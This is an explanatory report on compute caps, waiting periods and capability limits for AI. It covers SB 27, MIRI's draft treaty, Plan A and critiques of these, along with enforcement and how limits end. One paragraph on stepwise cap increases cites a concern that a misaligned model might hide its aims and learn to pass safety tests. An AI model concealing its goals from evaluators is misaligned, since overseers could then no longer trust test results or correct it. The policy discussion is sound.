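Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold would help identify the companies that have to slow down, without limiting the size of any training run.

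The bill would cap the percentage of compute that these companies may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Its waiting period would restart whenever a developer changed a model's parameters, so a developer would gain nothing by splitting an improvement into small steps. During the waiting period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security, but could not use it internally to automate frontier research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

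In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would target the pace of progress directly, but it needs an agreed scale for measuring capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have recently gained 16.6 points a year on its index, so a regulator could, for example, allow 8. However, developers learn a model's score only after training it, and they could keep improving their methods while waiting to release it. Capabilities might then jump when the limit ended.

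The table compares these limits with a training cap for each of the three aims.

| Limit | Freeze | Danger-only limit | Slowing | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cap | Possible if set well below the frontier and lowered over time | Possible if set below the danger onset, which nobody knows | Roughly halves the pace if set at the frontier | Better methods |
| Loss limit | No, because post-training continues | Weak, because a high loss does not show that a model is safe | Halves the pace at most, on Ivanov's central estimate | Post-training and manipulated scores |
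| Safety case | No, because harmless gains continue | The most direct fit, if auditors can judge the arguments | Only when auditors reject a case | Weak evidence and pressure to approve |
| Research-compute cap | Only near 0% | Weak, because one very large run is still legal | About a year, if set at 15% from January 2027 | Misclassified or hidden compute |
| Waiting period | No | Some help, by giving testers time | About two to five months for 60 to 90 days | Small updates and use by outsiders |
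| Limit on capability growth | Only if set at zero | Weak, because slower progress can still reach danger | The most direct fit | Disputed scales and unused research that builds up |

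## Enforcing, changing and lifting the limit

Governments can enforce a cap on training compute only if they can find the computers that someone might use to break it. The lower the cap, the fewer chips a violator needs, and the harder those chips are to find.

### Why a lower cap is harder to police

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. At full speed, 16 of them perform

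16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24, the treaty's cap, in about two years. Real training runs never achieve full speed, and at 40% of it, reaching the cap would take five years. Scher and colleagues still get two years because they assume 50% of full speed in a less precise number format that H100s process twice as fast.

With a higher cap, governments could ignore much larger clusters and still be sure that breaking the cap would take two years. The table scales up the full-speed figures, using Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and their rough judgement of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes.

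| Training cap (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in two years | Rough price | Finding a cluster that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 | 16,000 | $500 million | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^26 | 1,600 | $50 million | Unclear |
| 10^25 | 160 | $5 million | Unclear, and close to difficult |
| 10^24 | 16 | $500,000 | Difficult |
| 10^23 | 1 or 2 | $50,000 | Harder still |

A violator who wanted to finish faster would need more chips. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in three months takes about 130 H100s running at full speed, which is still a small cluster.

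Intelligence agencies can spot a large data centre by its size and power use. For smaller ones, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers. Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a declared facility. A country suspected of hiding chips would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block one on its own territory, and the other would then have to depend on its own intelligence agencies.

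Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the clusters that are easiest to find. Within 10 days, countries would declare clusters with more than 100,000 chips. They would declare those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was a similar compromise, since it left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. A staged start has the drawback of giving countries more time to hide chips.

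Even a good search would miss some AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. Running together at full speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in two hours and 10^26 in eight days. A single site that large would be easy to find, so the danger depends on how well people could use chips scattered across many small sites.

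A long freeze is the hardest to enforce. In the earlier example, the cap began at 10^26 FLOP and had to fall to about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years of sixfold annual gains. Sixteen H100s would reach that in under ten days, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips.

### How long governments could enforce a cap

In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Barnett sets no deadline for them to act, arguing that there are no clear points of no return because nobody knows how far chips can spread, or how capable a model must be, before control is lost.

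It does cite efficiency gains of between threefold and sixtyfold a year, which give a rough idea of the time available. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. At threefold a year, methods would improve enough after 4.2 years for 16 H100s to train it within two years, and after 6.7 years for a single H100 to do so. At sixtyfold a year, those improvements would take 1.1 and 1.8 years. Once one chip is enough, monitoring data centres no longer works. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

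Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make enforcement harder and sorts them by how easily governments could undo them. Better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips to unknown owners would be difficult to reverse, and so would new techniques for training one model across many small sites. Governments could more easily recover from a refusal to allow inspections or from heavy lobbying by AI companies, because those depend on political decisions that can change.

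Enforcement is still made easier by the fact that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Barnett wants governments to preserve this concentration, for example by encouraging small buyers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. Governments could also require chips that report their own location or reveal what kind of work they are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips of this kind secure enough for rival states to trust would take two to five years to develop. If AI methods improve quickly, a government that starts this work only when it wants a cap may finish too late.

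Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the AI Futures Project would consider limits on consumer hardware, or redesigned consumer chips, if production seemed likely to roughly double.

### Who may change the number

Under MIRI's draft, any lasting change to a compute threshold needs the consent of both the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. The technical body's tests of new models would inform these decisions, and all members would meet every three years to review the agreement.

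In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's process is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them.

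The veto that MIRI's draft gives to two countries lets either government block attempts to weaken the cap, but also attempts to tighten it as methods improve. If those improvements tripled what a given amount of compute could achieve each year, the same amount would achieve 27 times as much at the second review conference as at the first.

A reporting threshold can become outdated in two ways at the same time. Ordinary models cross it as companies spend more on training, which gives regulators more models to examine. Better methods also allow highly capable models to stay below it, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did at 10^26 FLOP. Raising the EU threshold, as France and Germany want, would ease the first problem but make the second worse.

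Commercial pressure on a training cap would be much greater. Barnett notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and expects them to lobby against restraint. They could succeed gradually, since ten yearly increases of 25%, each of which might look harmless, would raise a cap more than ninefold. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be more than 500,000-fold.

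One defence would be to lower the cap automatically each year by the estimated gain from better methods, unless both countries voted to hold it steady. A deadlock could then leave the cap stricter than either country wanted, so companies and governments that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to produce evidence for one. The automatic cuts would be too deep if research restrictions worked well, but the technical body's tests should show that.

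### What should end the limit

A danger-only limit can be lifted once there is evidence that developers can build more capable systems safely. Scher and colleagues would look for several years of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They would also want experts to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments to have strong controls on misuse. Even then, they suggest that development resume in a single project under global monitoring.

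A freeze meant to protect jobs should end when society can cope with further automation. Before lifting it, a government might require, for instance, that displaced workers receive most of their old income for several years and that retraining is available to those who want it. The government could meet both conditions even if nobody knew how to make a more capable model safe. Proof of safety might also strengthen the case for the freeze, because employers would trust a safe system with more work.

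Scher and colleagues mention that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the proposed limit. A treaty that adopts this suggestion should list the conditions separately. Otherwise, a government eager to resume AI development could present a generous benefits system as progress towards lifting a limit that exists because of the risk of extinction.

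### Raising a cap in steps

Governments could raise a cap in small steps, testing the models developers train under each new cap and continuing only if the results are reassuring. Smaller steps limit how far a training run can exceed the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. Suppose that amount is 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the cap starts at 10^24. A tenfold increase would allow a run with twice the dangerous amount. With 1.5-fold increases, the first run above that amount would exceed it by about 1%, and testers would already have studied four smaller models, including one trained at the original cap.

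Raising the cap in small steps takes time, though. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP takes twelve 1.5-fold increases, or three years if each round of testing lasts three months. Methods also keep improving during that time. If they improve threefold each year, each quarterly 1.5-fold step would almost double what the permitted compute could achieve, so regulators would have to raise the cap by less than the increase they intended.

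A test may also come too late, since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time it is finished. Testing partly trained versions helps, but later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, far more than a 1.5-fold step. Testers would therefore need to try the likely enhancements themselves or leave a large margin.

The model might also hide the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable system with the wrong aims might realise this and conceal it until it no longer needed to. If so, a series of good results would show that the model had learned to pass tests. Steps work best for dangers that grow gradually and visibly, such as help with hacking, and worst for deception, the danger that most worries supporters of a halt.

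### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for raising a limit gradually is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to place nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and companies publish their training methods.

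According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries then set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. Developers keep these systems in secure data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows only when the systems are reliably aligned. If they are not, the pause can continue indefinitely, as Rodriguez and Cox note.

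Plan A aims to stop only dangerous systems, and it would do little to protect jobs. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone lives on a "citizens' dividend" funded by the AI economy. A freeze meant to protect jobs, to be lifted once people had adequate income, would have ended by then, but Plan A's pause continues because nobody has yet solved alignment.

Plan A does not call for stopping earlier and waiting longer, mainly because agreements tend to break down. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the two countries let the last limits expire in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. The co-author estimates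 a roughly 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force governments to respond.

The same co-author estimates the chance of a great future at 95% under ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% under ten years of strict compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The co-author rates caps lower because researchers would spend the time studying weak models that may teach them little about stronger ones. These are personal guesses, and they compare a well-run Plan A with a crude cap. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but researchers would still lack more capable models to study. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

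Plan A is also vague about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but contains no decision procedures. If China thought the tests justified raising the ceiling and the United States did not, someone would need the authority to settle the disagreement. Under MIRI's draft, the ceiling would stay where it was if the two countries disagreed.

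### Chips and ideas stored up under a limit

Plan A slows the improvement of training methods but lets the world keep building chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this could make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous than never having had one. The extra chips, the "tinder" of the title, would make AI progress much faster if governments lost control of it.

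The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. Total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

speed-up = 5^(powers of ten of extra compute)

| Agreement collapses in | Extra compute since 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
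| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | Less than a day |

New methods would accumulate as well. Under Plan A, companies publish them, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that abandoned the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden ones. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try them.

To deal with this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and that China put its own in Canada. Under this arrangement, which the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each country would destroy its new data centres if the agreement collapsed, to keep the other from seizing them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips, in roughly the same balance as before the agreement.

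Forethought doubts that governments would destroy data centres to enforce a limit. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return, so it might prefer to race. Nuclear deterrence works by making countries afraid to attack, whereas this arrangement needs them to attack promptly, at enormous economic cost. A few days of hesitation might be too long. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying chips.

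Forethought would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting capabilities grow slowly through better methods. Governments could later switch to building chips if that proved safer. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying valuable data centres, which few governments would want to do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar plan and thinks tight limits on chip supply might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

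*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* replies that better methods leak to secret projects, while governments can guard chips. More compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text. Forethought accepts these advantages and is unsure which approach is safer overall. It favours starting with methods because that leaves room to change course later, which is a good reason when nobody knows whether destroying data centres would work.

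A training cap can cause the same build-up. Suppose the largest run before a five-year cap used 10^26 FLOP, and the largest possible run grows with the world's stock of chips. The table shows how large the first run could be if the cap ended suddenly, measured by the compute today's methods would need to match it.

| During the five years | Growth in what the largest run can achieve | Equivalent with today's methods |
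| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips double and methods improve threefold each year | About 7,800-fold | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Chips double and methods improve twofold each year | About 1,000-fold | 10^29 FLOP |
| No growth in chips, and methods improve twofold each year | 32-fold | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| No growth in chips or methods | None | 10^26 FLOP |

Much of this growth might have happened without a cap, but developers and regulators would have seen the models in between. If the cap ends as planned, governments can avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps, however many chips exist. The stored-up compute is dangerous mainly if the cap collapses, because countries racing each other would not wait to scale up gradually.

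MIRI's draft tries to limit the build-up by restricting research and letting the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. That rule might not restrain a determined government. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

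Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would be more drastic. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and accept that this could let a country break out of their agreement sooner.

How much the build-up should count against a cap depends on the risk without a cap. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster would change little. But if the risk were only 10% because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the build-up could make things much worse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts this kind of build-up among the costs of restraint, but still concludes that governments should try hard to gain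 the ability to restrain AI.

A sudden end to a freeze on AI could also harm workers, who need years to move to other jobs. If a freeze meant to protect jobs collapsed after five years, employers could gain several years' worth of better models within months, and workers would face all the postponed changes at once. A government that freezes AI to protect jobs therefore needs to plan a gradual end from the start, even if it considers the next models safe.
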